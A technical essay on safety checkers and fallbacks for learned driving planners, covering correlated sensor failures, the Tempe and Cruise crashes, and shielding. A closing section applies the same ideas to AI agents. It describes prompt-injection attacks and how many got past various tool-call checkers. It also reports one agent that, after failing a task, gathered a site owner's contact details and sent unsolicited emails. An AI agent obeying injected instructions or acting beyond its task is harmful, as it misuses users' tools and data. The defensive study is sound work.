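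Weast uses two subsystems, one with cameras and one with radar and lidar. If each fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, they fail together once in 100 million hours. A direct test of 10 million hours would take 300 million miles at Weast's assumed speed of 30 miles per hour, only slightly more than Waymo had driven by June 2026. Weast puts the distance at 30 billion miles and calls the test infeasible for that reason.

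### What shared failures do to the arithmetic

Suppose two subsystems each miss a danger once in 30,000 hours. If the misses are independent, both miss in the same hour about once in 900 million hours. But mud, fog or a bug in shared code can disable both at once. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) gives the joint failure rate as approximately ρp + p², where p is each subsystem's failure rate and ρ is the correlation between their failures (not the response time ρ in RSS). When failures are rare, ρ is roughly the fraction of one subsystem's failures that the other has too.

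| Each subsystem fails once in | Share of failures in common | Both fail once in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30,000 hours | None | 900 million hours |
| 30,000 hours | 0.01% | 225 million hours |
| 30,000 hours | 1% | 3 million hours |
| 300,000 hours | 1% | 30 million hours |

If the two subsystems share 1 percent of their failures, the joint failure rate is about 300 times higher than if they share none. The last row shows that making both subsystems ten times better then lowers the joint rate only tenfold, whereas it would fall a hundredfold if their failures were independent.

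This exposes a weakness in the RSS bound. With *p* at one in 100,000 hours, the bound meets the target only if *c* is below about 1.7. If 1 percent of failures are shared, *c* is about 1,000, and it grows as the subsystems improve. The paper treats *c* as a modest constant and supports this only with a qualitative argument that the sensors fail differently. Bad weather affects cameras but not radar, and irrelevant metal objects confuse radar but not cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but it makes cameras miss objects and lidar detect objects that aren't there.

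Gottschalk and colleagues also calculated that proving the correlation is low enough would take about as much data as testing the whole system directly. They estimate that this means at least 1.5 trillion labelled images, at a cost of over a trillion euros. In the same best case, testing two independent subsystems would take only 52 million images, but a correlation of 0.01 raises the figure to 37 billion. The case for independence therefore has to rest mostly on engineering arguments about the causes of errors, because nobody can collect enough data to confirm it statistically.

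### How correlated the failures are

The best recent measurement comes from *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026), which ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on 187,544 labelled objects from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. Within 10 metres of the car, the camera detector missed 18.7 percent of objects and the lidar detector missed 15.6 percent. Both detectors missed the same object in 5.2 percent of cases, 1.8 times the 2.9 percent expected if their misses were independent.

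The ratio of 1.8 is small only because each detector misses so many objects. The correlation between their misses is about 0.16. If it stayed the same for subsystems that fail once in 30,000 hours, they would fail together about once in 190,000 hours. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because these are research detectors, and the study counts individual objects instead of hours and doesn't include radar. Very rare failures may also have different causes from common ones. Still, some objects are clearly hard for both sensors. Across all distances, both detectors missed 46 percent of bicycles, compared with 23 percent of cars.

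Gottschalk and colleagues found much higher correlations between networks that classify handwritten letters or small photographs. Even with separate training data and different designs, the correlation was about 0.6. Training the networks to make different mistakes could reduce it to zero, but made each network worse. The researchers caution that these results don't carry over directly to physically different sensors.

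Even different kinds of sensor can share a calibration or software fault, and Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) warn in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* that redundancy can then fail. They sort faults by origin into hardware, environment, calibration, software and combinations of these. Their open-source toolkit can add 94 kinds of fault to recorded data, at four levels of severity. An auditor could use it to find faults that disable both subsystems.

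Combining the sensors in one network doesn't provide redundancy either. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) removed all the lidar data from detectors that used both lidar and cameras. The detectors then found no objects, although the cameras were still working. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging redundancy by the failure conditions it covers, because the number of sensors is a poor measure of that.

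### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The car had a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and reported no sensor faults. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, reconstructed how the car's software had interpreted the sensor data on her.

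| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
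| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it had no record of her movement across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design didn't allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but delayed braking for one second, as Uber had programmed it to do out of concern about false alarms. By then it could not avoid a collision within its braking limit, so it sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. The safety driver had been looking down for most of the last six seconds and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, at 39 miles per hour.

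At the first detection, the car was about 108 metres from the point of impact. With Intel's starting values, it needed about 90 metres to react and stop, so it had enough room. But a distance rule would not have made it brake. RSS treats a situation as dangerous only if the lengthwise and sideways distances are both unsafe, and an object that is standing still in the next lane, or driving along it, isn't moving sideways. Until 1.5 seconds before the impact, the object was falsely described in one of these two ways, so even a perfectly verified checker would have approved the plan.

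Weast argues that RSS can cope with a changing classification by using worst-case limits that cover whatever the object might be. In Tempe, that would have worked only if the software had kept the pedestrian's sideways speed or the checker had assumed that any stationary object near the lane might move into it. Under that assumption, the car would have to slow down for parked cars and roadside signs.

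A simple rule with good detection would probably have saved her. Volvo, which built the car, simulated its own emergency braking system on 20 variations of her movement, assuming ideal sensors. The system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. But adding a second system can create a shared failure as well as prevent one. Volvo's system was off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other.

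Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told investigators the new version would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact.

The failure in Tempe was also repeatable, since anyone crossing there could have triggered it. An average failure rate can hide such a failure if the situation is rare in the test data. According to AEE Mobility's *New safety architecture for autonomous driving*, Mobileye's engineers no longer rely on the average alone and now also require a self-driving system to exclude unreasonable risks.

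### Margins for position and speed

The simplest remedy for measurement errors is to apply the rule to the worst values consistent with the measurement. The RSS paper considers an error of 10 percent in distance achievable with reasonably priced sensors. If the front car's speed could also be 1 m/s lower than measured, the 89-metre gap becomes about 101 metres as measured by the car, or 4.1 seconds instead of 3.6. The increase is modest, but it doesn't protect against hitting an object that the software has missed.

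Learned perception rarely comes with a reliable error limit, so engineers have to estimate one. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, trained a network to predict, for each perception output, the range of real situations that could have produced it. The car then acts on the riskiest of them. They tested this on 45 simulated cruise-control runs in various weather conditions, all of which had become unsafe with the original software. The correction kept 33 of them safe, and those runs took 2.8 percent longer on average. They attribute the 12 failures to real situations that fell outside the predicted range. The 2.8 percent probably understates how intrusive the method would be, because it excludes needless slowing on runs that were already safe.

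*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes a version of RSS that works in a similar way. If the perception software estimates a 99 percent probability that the real scene is in a set of possible scenes, the checker permits only actions that are safe in all of them. If the estimate is accurate, those actions are at least 99 percent likely to be safe. A higher probability requires a larger set, which leaves the car fewer permitted actions.

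### Treating unseen space as occupied

A missed object is dangerous because the software usually treats road as empty when it detects nothing there. A more cautious checker counts space as free only when a sensor has confirmed it. The car must then be able to stop for a stationary obstacle just beyond the confirmed space. With a one-second response and braking of 4 m/s², it could drive at about 25 m/s with 100 metres of clear view, 16 m/s with 50 metres, and 11 m/s with 25 metres, which is close to how a careful person drives in fog. RSS avoids the much more restrictive assumption that every unseen spot hides something moving fast.

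*Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) describes a narrower version that places a perception monitor in front of the RSS check. When the monitor detects an error, the check can use worst-case values for the suspect measurement and normal values for everything else. The car loses little freedom while perception is working, but the protection depends on the monitor detecting the error.

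### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Perception networks are least reliable on inputs unlike their training data, so a monitor can try to recognise such inputs and make the car slow down. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) surveys monitors for learned perception. A common signal is the network's own uncertainty, but Gottschalk and colleagues' results suggest that this signal is weakest where a monitor is most needed. The correlation between their networks' errors was close to 1 on the images where the networks were most confident. On the least confident images, it was about 0.25 for networks with separate training data. A monitor triggered by uncertainty, or by disagreement between two networks, would miss most of the confident errors that the networks share.

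A strict monitor also rejects correct detections. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) combined several lidar detectors by vote. The accepted detections matched most of the labelled cars in one public dataset but fewer than half in another, where the detectors had completed only about half of their planned training. The paper concludes that evidence for a product must come from that product's operating domain.

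### Statistical bounds

Conformal prediction uses recorded errors to set a margin with a known limit on its failure rate. Engineers measure the perception error on *n* examples that they didn't use for training and take the largest error as the margin. If the next example comes from the same conditions, its error exceeds the margin with a probability of at most 1/(n + 1). With 999 examples, the limit is one in 1,000. Engineers who can accept more frequent failures can use a smaller margin, such as the tenth-largest error, which raises the limit to one in 100. The method works with any network, however its errors are distributed.

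*Perceive With Confidence* (2024) aims to provide statistical assurances for navigation that uses learned perception. The clearance check described earlier, which gave a pedestrian more room in simulation, also uses conformal prediction.

Conformal prediction can't replace the independence argument, because setting an error limit of one in a billion would take about a billion independent examples. Successive images from one drive are nearly identical, so they don't count as independent. *Uncertainty Evaluation* notes that even separate recordings in nuScenes aren't independent if they come from the same drive.

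The guarantee is also an average over all conditions. A margin that fails one time in 100 overall could almost never fail by day but often fail for pedestrians at night. Auditors should therefore ask for a separate margin for each important combination of road user, distance and lighting. Each margin needs its own examples, though, and the rarest combinations will have the widest margins.

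## Connecting the envelope to the learned planner and choosing a fallback

When a checker rejects a learned planner's proposal, something else has to take control of the car, often within a tenth of a second. Engineers can design the system to switch to a simpler controller, change the rejected action just enough to make it safe, remove unsafe actions before the planner chooses, or run a second complete driving system beside the learned one. These designs fail in different ways, and all need a fallback for when no good option is left.

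### Switching to a simple controller

In the Simplex design, a decision module lets the learned planner drive as long as a simple, verified controller could still take over safely. The hard part is timing the switch. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* derives a rule for a car that must stop at a chosen point on the hard shoulder. The simple controller can stop the car there if the remaining distance is at least v²/2b, where v is the car's speed and b its braking rate.

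The software runs in cycles, and a decision to switch takes effect only in the next cycle. Until then the learned planner might accelerate as hard as the car can. The module therefore tests whether the distance would still be enough after two cycles of full acceleration, and switches if it wouldn't.

At 25 m/s, with Intel's starting values for braking and acceleration, the formula alone gives 78 metres. The module has to switch at about 88 metres if a cycle lasts a tenth of a second and at 185 metres if it lasts one second, so a slow checker takes control from the planner much earlier.

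The rule lets the planner resume as soon as the two-cycle test succeeds again. A car close to the threshold could therefore alternate between the two controllers, braking and releasing every few cycles. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists instability and sudden jerks among the common effects of switching between different kinds of controller. Requiring some extra distance before the planner resumes would make the car switch less often but lengthen interventions.

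A graded check can also give earlier warning than a yes-or-no check. *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues, 2019) translates two of the RSS rules into a logic that scores each moment by how far the car is from breaking a rule. The score is positive while the car complies and negative once it doesn't. The computation was efficient even on recordings of heavy traffic, so a decision module could plausibly use the score to request a gentler plan before it has to switch to the fallback.

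Simplex doesn't require trusting the planner, but it relies completely on the decision module, the simple controller and the measurements they use. It fails if the module switches too late or if the simple controller can't handle the car's situation when it takes over. For example, a controller verified only for stopping in its lane is little help when the car is halfway through a lane change.

### Correcting the action

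Control barrier functions, described earlier, replace a rejected action with the permitted one closest to it:

chosen action = the *a* in the permitted set that minimises |a − a_planner|²

If the planner outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s² and the envelope allows at most 0.5 m/s², the car accelerates at 0.5 m/s². Passengers may not notice, and the planner still controls everything the envelope doesn't restrict.

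Engineers have to trust the model that predicts each action's effects, because the corrected action often lies exactly on the edge of the permitted set, where a small error in the model can put the car outside the set. They also have to trust the optimiser, since a failed calculation can cause a false alarm, as it sometimes did in the Munich team's commuter test. If the permitted set is empty, for instance because one rule requires hard braking and another forbids it, no corrected action exists and the car needs a separate fallback.

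Even a correct envelope can produce poor driving if the planner doesn't account for its restrictions. Suppose the planner plans to pass a parked lorry by pulling out early, but the checker reduces the steering at each step because there is a car in the next lane. If the planner keeps outputting the same manoeuvre, the car ends up stopped behind the lorry without having broken any rule. A planner that accounted for the restriction could have slowed down and merged behind the other car.

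### Removing unsafe actions from the menu

Shielding, the third approach, comes from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* by Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, presented in 2018. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, with a reward for good results, and the paper's aim was to make the trials safe as well as the finished policy. The method has these steps:

1. Engineers write the safety requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or never happen.
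2. They build a simplified, finite model of the surroundings that includes every movement relevant to safety.
3. An algorithm treats the model as a game in which the surroundings always make the worst possible move. It finds every state from which the learner can avoid breaking the requirement forever.
4. In each of those states, the shield permits exactly the actions that lead to another such state, whatever the surroundings do.

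The shield can give the learner this list before it chooses, or wait for the choice and replace it if it is unsafe. Because of step 3, the list is never empty as long as the car starts in a safe state and the model is right. In one of the paper's tests, a simulated car with the shield could learn to drive round a block without hitting a wall while learning.

Menus suit planners that choose among a few commands. The planner used by Yan and colleagues has five: faster, slower, hold speed, change lane left and change lane right. If the gap ahead is 60 metres and RSS requires 89, a shield would remove "faster" and "hold speed". It would keep a lane change only if the neighbouring lane had enough room and the car could still brake as required. A planner that outputs a continuous trajectory has no list of commands to filter, so engineers have to divide its options into a grid or use correction.

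The shield's safety depends on the finite model being accurate. If the model leaves out reversing vehicles, so does the game, and the shield permits actions that are unsafe near a reversing lorry. The number of states grows rapidly with each additional road user, which tempts engineers to simplify the model where traffic is most complicated.

Yan and colleagues instead use a safe-distance rule to determine which of up to 11 learned networks are active for lane keeping or lane changing. They report large improvements in safety and efficiency over existing methods in simulated traffic. But selecting a network doesn't verify what it then does. The simulator also supplied exact positions and speeds for every vehicle, so the tests didn't include the sensor errors that a real checker has to tolerate.

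### Running a second driving system

A second full driving system can keep the car going instead of only braking. *The Safety Shell* (2023) describes a design that runs several driving channels in parallel and uses software to choose among them and a fallback trajectory according to estimated risk. With two channels, this design let the car continue its journey in hazardous scenarios more often than any other two-channel design it was compared with. It was also safer than one established design in tests where the car detected objects late. The researchers think that with more planners, one is more likely to find a way around a hazard, so the car is less likely to get stuck on its fallback.

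A new difficulty arises when the two systems disagree. If one plans to pass a stationary van and the other plans to stop behind it, the selector has to estimate which plan is riskier. That estimate depends on perception and prediction, so the selector is harder to verify than a distance formula. Two systems that share cameras, maps or training data can also make the same mistake, which makes the choice look easy even though both plans are dangerous.

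*The Safety Shell* also acknowledges that if every channel and the fallback face an unreasonable risk at once, the selector keeps the fallback even when another channel would be less dangerous, because its logic assumes that the fallback is good enough. Someone has to decide in advance whether a proved fallback should still take precedence over an unproved plan that looks better when an accident is unavoidable.

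### What the experiments found

*SafetyNet* (2021) reports one of the clearest measurements of a fallback layer. The paper describes a planner trained on 300 hours of human driving and a layer that checked its planned trajectories against simple rules. If a trajectory broke a rule, the car followed a fallback trajectory instead. The paper compares simulated drives with and without this layer, and also reports driving a real car with it in central San Francisco.

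| Measure in simulation | Change with the fallback layer |
| --- | --- |
| Collisions | 95% fewer |
| Close calls | 40% fewer |
| Uncomfortable braking | 92% less |
| Passive driving | 29.5% more |

With the layer on, collisions were close to zero whether or not the planner was well trained, as a checker is meant to ensure. Uncomfortable braking also fell, which is more surprising and suggests that interventions don't have to be harsh. Close calls fell less, which suggests that the layer often prevented contact without restoring a comfortable margin.

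The most common reasons for rejecting a trajectory were that it went off the road surface, touched the predicted path of another road user, left an infeasible gap, required impossible steering or hit a stationary object. Because the collision check relied on predictions of other road users' movements, rather than the worst-case limits RSS uses, it could fail when a driver did something unpredicted. In one case, an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed while the car was driving close to the dividing line, and the combination exposed a fault in the implementation.

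Recent improvements are smaller. The layer tested in *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, for example, reduced collisions by only 17 percent. The two studies used different planners and simulators, so we can't use these figures to rank the designs. They do show that adding checks to a planner doesn't reduce crashes by a predictable amount.

Intervention rates vary just as much, from under 2 percent for the Munich checker on recorded human driving to about 40 percent for the drone's safety layer. At 40 percent, the layer controls much of the flight, so its smoothness and efficiency matter as much as its safety.

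### Training with the checker switched on

A planner trained without a checker has had no training on cases where its commands are overruled, so it can fail when a checker is added later. The drone, for example, came to a standstill when researchers added the layer after training. Training with the checker in place avoids this mismatch, because the planner learns which of its commands the car will carry out.

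But the planner may also learn to rely on the checker. Suppose the envelope limits acceleration to 1 m/s². If the planner requests 1.5 or 3.5 m/s², the envelope reduces either request to 1, so the car moves identically and the planner gets the same reward. Training therefore doesn't teach the planner to prefer the smaller request, or to stay within the limit.

The shield designed by Alshiekh and colleagues lets developers penalize the learner for each unsafe proposal, so that it gradually stops making them. Without the penalty, the finished policy may still propose unsafe actions, because the shield always replaced them with safe ones during training. The researchers accept this as long as the shield stays on after training. The drone policy that hit a wall without its safety layer fits the same pattern.

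Relying on the checker is harmless only if it catches every unsafe proposal. Suppose it misses one in a thousand, for instance because of sensor errors. If the planner makes one unsafe proposal per 1,000 hours, one gets through every million hours. If training with the checker leads the planner to make one every hour, one gets through every 1,000 hours, even though the checker hasn't changed. An auditor should therefore measure how often the planner makes unsafe proposals and test it in simulation with the checker off.

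A penalty is useful alongside a checker but is a poor replacement for one. A large penalty teaches the planner to stay far from the edge of the envelope, which makes the car more cautious than the rules require. With a small penalty, the planner may incur it occasionally to make faster progress. Yan and colleagues note that methods relying on penalties alone can still permit violations, especially early in training or when conditions differ from those in training.

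In *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026) train the emergency controller as well as the regular one. The regular controller aims for efficiency, while the emergency controller aims to keep the system inside a safe set. They train the emergency controller on the assumption that the regular controller takes the worst action it could, so its protection doesn't depend on the regular controller behaving well.

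The researchers measure safety as the long-run chance of never leaving the safe set, which is a strict requirement. If a car that takes ten steps a second has a 99.99 percent chance of staying safe at each step, its chance of staying safe for a full hour is under 3 percent. The researchers proved that their algorithm converges and tested it on a grid world and a simulated navigation task. But a learned emergency controller still gives up the main advantage of Simplex, a fallback simple enough to verify directly.

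### What Nvidia, Mobileye and Waymo have documented

All three companies now describe a learned driver with some separate safety layer. They publish much more about having these layers than about how well the layers work.

Nvidia's software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA is a parallel design. According to Nvidia's launch announcement, a neural network trained end to end does the core driving, and a classical system beside it adds redundancy and guardrails. Kani writes in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* that the redundancy extends across sensing, planning and execution. Nvidia calls the classical system "safety-certified" on its product page.

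None of these descriptions explains how the car chooses between the two systems when they disagree. Huang outlined the method in a January 2026 keynote, saying that an evaluator lets the learned system drive when confidence in it is high and otherwise returns control to the classical one. Gottschalk and colleagues found that networks can make the same error with high confidence, so confidence is a doubtful basis for this choice.

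Euro NCAP, the European crash-test organisation, named the CLA the best performer among the 49 models it tested in 2025. Its tests cover crash protection and functions such as emergency braking, lane keeping and speed assistance, but they don't measure how often the classical system overrides the learned one, or how often those overrides are correct. In the CLA's favour, Kani also cites a cybersecurity certificate and an independent assessment against UN requirements for complex electronics.

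The CLA's driver also has to supervise, so a person remains the last fallback. Nvidia describes the same two-part design in the new Mercedes S-Class as ready for Level 4, at which the car drives within set conditions without relying on a person to supervise or take over.

Mobileye gives its largest models less direct control of the car. Mobileye's *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026) describes a driving policy that learns through self-play, in which simulated road users practise against each other on real road layouts. A slower model that combines vision and language interprets unusual scenes and advises the planner, but outputs no trajectories. Fast software "governed by formal safety layers" handles everything critical to safety.

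The slow model's decisions seem to affect safety in some cases, although Mobileye says they don't. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a burning vehicle beside a clear lane, where a similar model can prompt the car to turn around. A checker based on distances and speeds would let the car drive past the fire, so the safe decision depends on the slow model.

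Mobileye arranges the whole system as Primary-Guardian-Fallback. The primary subsystem proposes a decision, the guardian checks whether it is acceptable, and the fallback takes over if it isn't. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”* reports that the system is intended to fail only when at least two subsystems fail, and the logic supports this. A bad decision gets through if the primary is wrong and the guardian accepts its decision, or if the guardian rejects the primary's decision and the fallback is wrong. In the second case, either the primary was also wrong or the guardian was wrong to reject its decision. If the subsystems fail independently, each at a rate *p*, the total failure rate is about 3p². As with redundant sensors, shared failures can make the true rate far higher.

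In describing its safety methodology, Mobileye sets a goal of "zero events" for driving policy, meaning that the car never causes an accident, and claims that RSS achieves this without predicting what others will do. RSS doesn't predict a particular driver's next move, but its limits on braking and acceleration are predictions about drivers in general. The zero is therefore a guarantee from the RSS proof that depends on those predictions, not a count of crashes. Mobileye (2026) also reports that TÜV SÜD, a certification body, recommended its safety management system for Level 4 in March 2026. The recommendation is evidence about how the company manages safety, but only indirect evidence about the checker.

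According to *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo's layer checks every trajectory its learned driver proposes against physical constraints and traffic laws and acts as a "hard backstop". But the layer is itself AI-based, using techniques from reinforcement learning and generative AI. It is therefore not a small, provable checker of the kind Jackson and colleagues had in mind, although parts of it might be.

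It is also unclear how independent the layer is. Waymo calls it independent, but its 2025 description says the same foundation model generates both the car's trajectories and the signals for validating them. The car runs smaller models trained to imitate larger ones built on that foundation model. If the foundation model fails to represent a road user, the trajectory and the validation signal could both be wrong for the same reason. Waymo may have other safeguards against this, but it hasn't described them in these accounts.

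Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) quotes Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, saying that even the best models "still hallucinate". That is a good reason to have a validation layer, but if the layer is also a model, it could hallucinate too. Waymo has the strongest evidence of the three companies, because its cars have a long public record of fewer crashes than human drivers. But that record covers the whole system, and without figures for how often the validation layer intervenes and how often it is right, outsiders can't tell how much of the safety comes from it.

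### When the fallback causes the harm

Whether a stop is safe depends on where it happens and what the car does next, but engineers often assume that a stationary car is safe. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024), for example, defines a fail-safe as the ability to take control and bring the car to a safe stop.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked hard but still hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to about 7 miles per hour.

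The second movement was a fallback. Cruise had designed its cars to leave the traffic lane after some kinds of crash, because a stopped car can cause another crash. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated for Cruise, found that the software had misread the impact as a side collision and had lost track of the pedestrian. Cruise later recalled 950 cars to change how they respond to a crash. California had already suspended the company's driverless permits by then.

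A distance rule would not have stopped the pull-over, because the software no longer had a position for the person it needed to avoid. A simple contact rule might have stopped it by requiring the car to stay still after hitting a person or anything it can't identify, until someone confirms that it is safe to move.

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed the weakness of such a rule. It hit about 130,000 customers and darkened traffic lights across the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. By Waymo's account, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But sometimes a car first requested confirmation from remote staff. The power cut led to so many requests that replies were late. Cars waited in the road and added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service.

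Waiting for confirmation is a reasonable fallback for one car, and it may have passed every test that involved only one. Suppose 20 remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 2,400 requests an hour. If 3,000 arrive in an hour, 600 cars are still waiting at the end of it, and the last will wait another 15 minutes. Waymo said afterwards that it would give its cars information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively.

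A more capable fallback reduces these dangers but requires more assumptions. The pull-over case study in *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture* assumes that the other cars keep a constant speed while the ego vehicle crosses two lanes. Real drivers change speed, so the car may have to abandon the manoeuvre halfway. Engineers should therefore probably give a car several fallbacks, such as continuing to a safer place, pulling over, or stopping in lane, and prove that the car can switch from each one to a simpler one if an assumption fails.

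### Testing a fallback

Mobileye requires that unreasonable risks be excluded. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) add that the provider must say openly where it draws the line between reasonable and unreasonable risks. Driving Vision News' report gives a baby lying in the road as an example of an unreasonable risk and two simultaneous flat tyres as an example of a reasonable one. By that standard, a fallback that fails in a repeatable way, as Cruise's did, is unacceptable however rarely the situation occurs. Each test below checks for one such failure.

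| Test | What counts as a failure |
| --- | --- |
| Start the fallback from every kind of state in which the checker may trigger it, with the worst permitted sensor error | The car can't finish the manoeuvre safely |
| Disable each sensor, computer and map in turn | One fault disables both the planner and the fallback |
| Give the fallback a wrong diagnosis, such as a side impact instead of a frontal one | The car moves when it should stay still |
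| Place a dummy under, against and just outside the view of a stopped car | The car moves off without confirming that the space is clear |
| Stop the car on level crossings, in tunnels and outside fire stations | The car stays there when it could safely leave |
| Interrupt a pull-over halfway by having another car speed up or brake | The car has no safe way to abandon the manoeuvre |
| Trigger the fallback in many cars at once, with traffic lights and mobile networks down | Remote staff can't keep up, or the cars block emergency vehicles |
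| Restore the planner while conditions are close to the threshold | Control alternates rapidly, or the car resumes the plan that caused the rejection |

Engineers can run most of these tests in simulation first, but they should repeat the contact tests with a real car and a dummy. The software that failed in San Francisco would pass in a simulator that doesn't represent a person under the car.

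## Writing enforceable rules for general AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools, for instance to read email, edit files or send money. Like a learned driving planner, it proposes actions that a simpler program can check first. The most studied danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or an invoice, and the agent obeys them. Agents also go wrong without an attacker. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mention an agent that failed to find something on a website, so it collected the owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails.

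Engineers can build an envelope for an agent in roughly the same order as for a car. They list the actions a checker can intercept, decide which information the checker may trust, write the conditions, choose a fallback, and keep the checker where the agent can't alter it. The main difference is that the right envelope depends on the request. For example, an agent should be allowed to send money when the user asks it to refund someone, but not when the user asks for a summary of the inbox.

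### Listing the actions

A driving planner affects the world only through the steering, throttle and brakes. An agent's equivalent is the tool call. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks tool calls because all of an agent's outside effects pass through them. A call also has a name and separate arguments, such as a recipient and an amount, which a program can compare with a rule.

The next step is to rank the tools by the harm they can do. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) separates tools that only read from tools that change something, and scores the second group out of 10. Writing a file scores 3, sending an email 5, deleting a file 7, running a system command 8, changing an industrial control setting 9, and sending out confidential data 10. The scores don't depend on content, so writing a false report to a file scores 3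 even if someone would act on it.

A checker works best with narrow tools. It can easily check a payment tool that takes a recipient and an amount. But a tool that runs any Python program can do almost anything, so the checker would have to work out what the program does. In tests with long tasks, Tiffany and colleagues therefore switched off such a tool and required specific rules for terminal commands.

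The agent's written answer to the user isn't a tool call, so these checkers don't cover it. In one of Tiffany and colleagues' tests, 36 percent of the attacks that got through were instances of a single attack, which only tried to make the agent output a certain sentence.

### Deciding what the checker may trust

An agent's checker has an advantage over a car's because it can read the amount of a proposed payment exactly, without a neural network. But it still needs a rule for which statements count as facts. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) accepts only tool results and the user's own messages. If the agent writes that the user has approved a transfer, the checker ignores that claim. Each approval also works only once, so an agent that retries a failed payment has to ask again.

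Tool results can contain an attacker's text too. Tiffany and colleagues let the checker use them as data for a condition that is already fixed. For the request to refund last week's sender, the agent must first list the transactions, and may then pay only a sender and an amount on that list. Text in a transaction record can't change this condition. However, Tiffany and colleagues assume that tools behave as documented. A false record could still lead the checker to approve a wrong payment, much as a false measurement can mislead RSS.

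### Writing the conditions

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives each rule a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In the paper's example, a bank transfer triggers a check of whether the recipient is a verified family member, and if not, the system asks the user. AgentSpec permits anything that no rule mentions, whereas Progent blocks anything that no rule allows. Blocking by default is safer for payments and deletions, because a forgotten rule then causes a refusal that somebody notices.

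Rule writers must also decide whether to allow an action when information is missing. Yu and colleagues distinguish a prohibition, which blocks an action while some condition holds, from a precondition, which blocks it until some condition holds. If the checker has no record of the relevant fact, a prohibition lets the action through and a precondition stops it. Yu and colleagues therefore prefer preconditions for approvals and identity checks.

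Wang, Poskitt and Sun gave 25 kinds of risky instruction to an agent that writes and runs code. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the researchers' rules flagged 333. The rules caught 91 percent of the programs outside two categories in which the agent's code didn't contain the intended flaw. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and let about one in six run because they were harmless. In simulated household tasks, the rules stopped every hazardous task, while the share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. The researchers wrote the rules by hand from the test set's descriptions of the risks, so the results are weak evidence of how well the rules would handle risks that nobody has described in advance.

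A rule language also doesn't help anyone derive the right rule. One of AgentSpec's example rules, for a self-driving car, sets the following distance to 10 metres when the vehicle ahead is closer than that, whatever the speed. AgentSpec would enforce this rule exactly as written, although RSS with Intel's starting values requires 28 metres even at 10 m/s.

How a condition is coded also matters. Aljumaily and colleagues tried 33 forms of attack on checkers of increasing strictness. A list of permitted tools would have let 27 through, and simple checks on the tools' arguments would have let 18 through. More careful checks of the same kind let 6 through. A checker that tied each permission to the user's task and restricted where confidential data could go let only one through.

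### Letting a model write the rules

Writing rules by hand for every task is impractical, so most recent systems use a language model to draft them. When Wang, Poskitt and Sun had OpenAI's o1 write the household rules, about 96 percent of the interventions were correct, but the rules missed 29 percent of the hazards.

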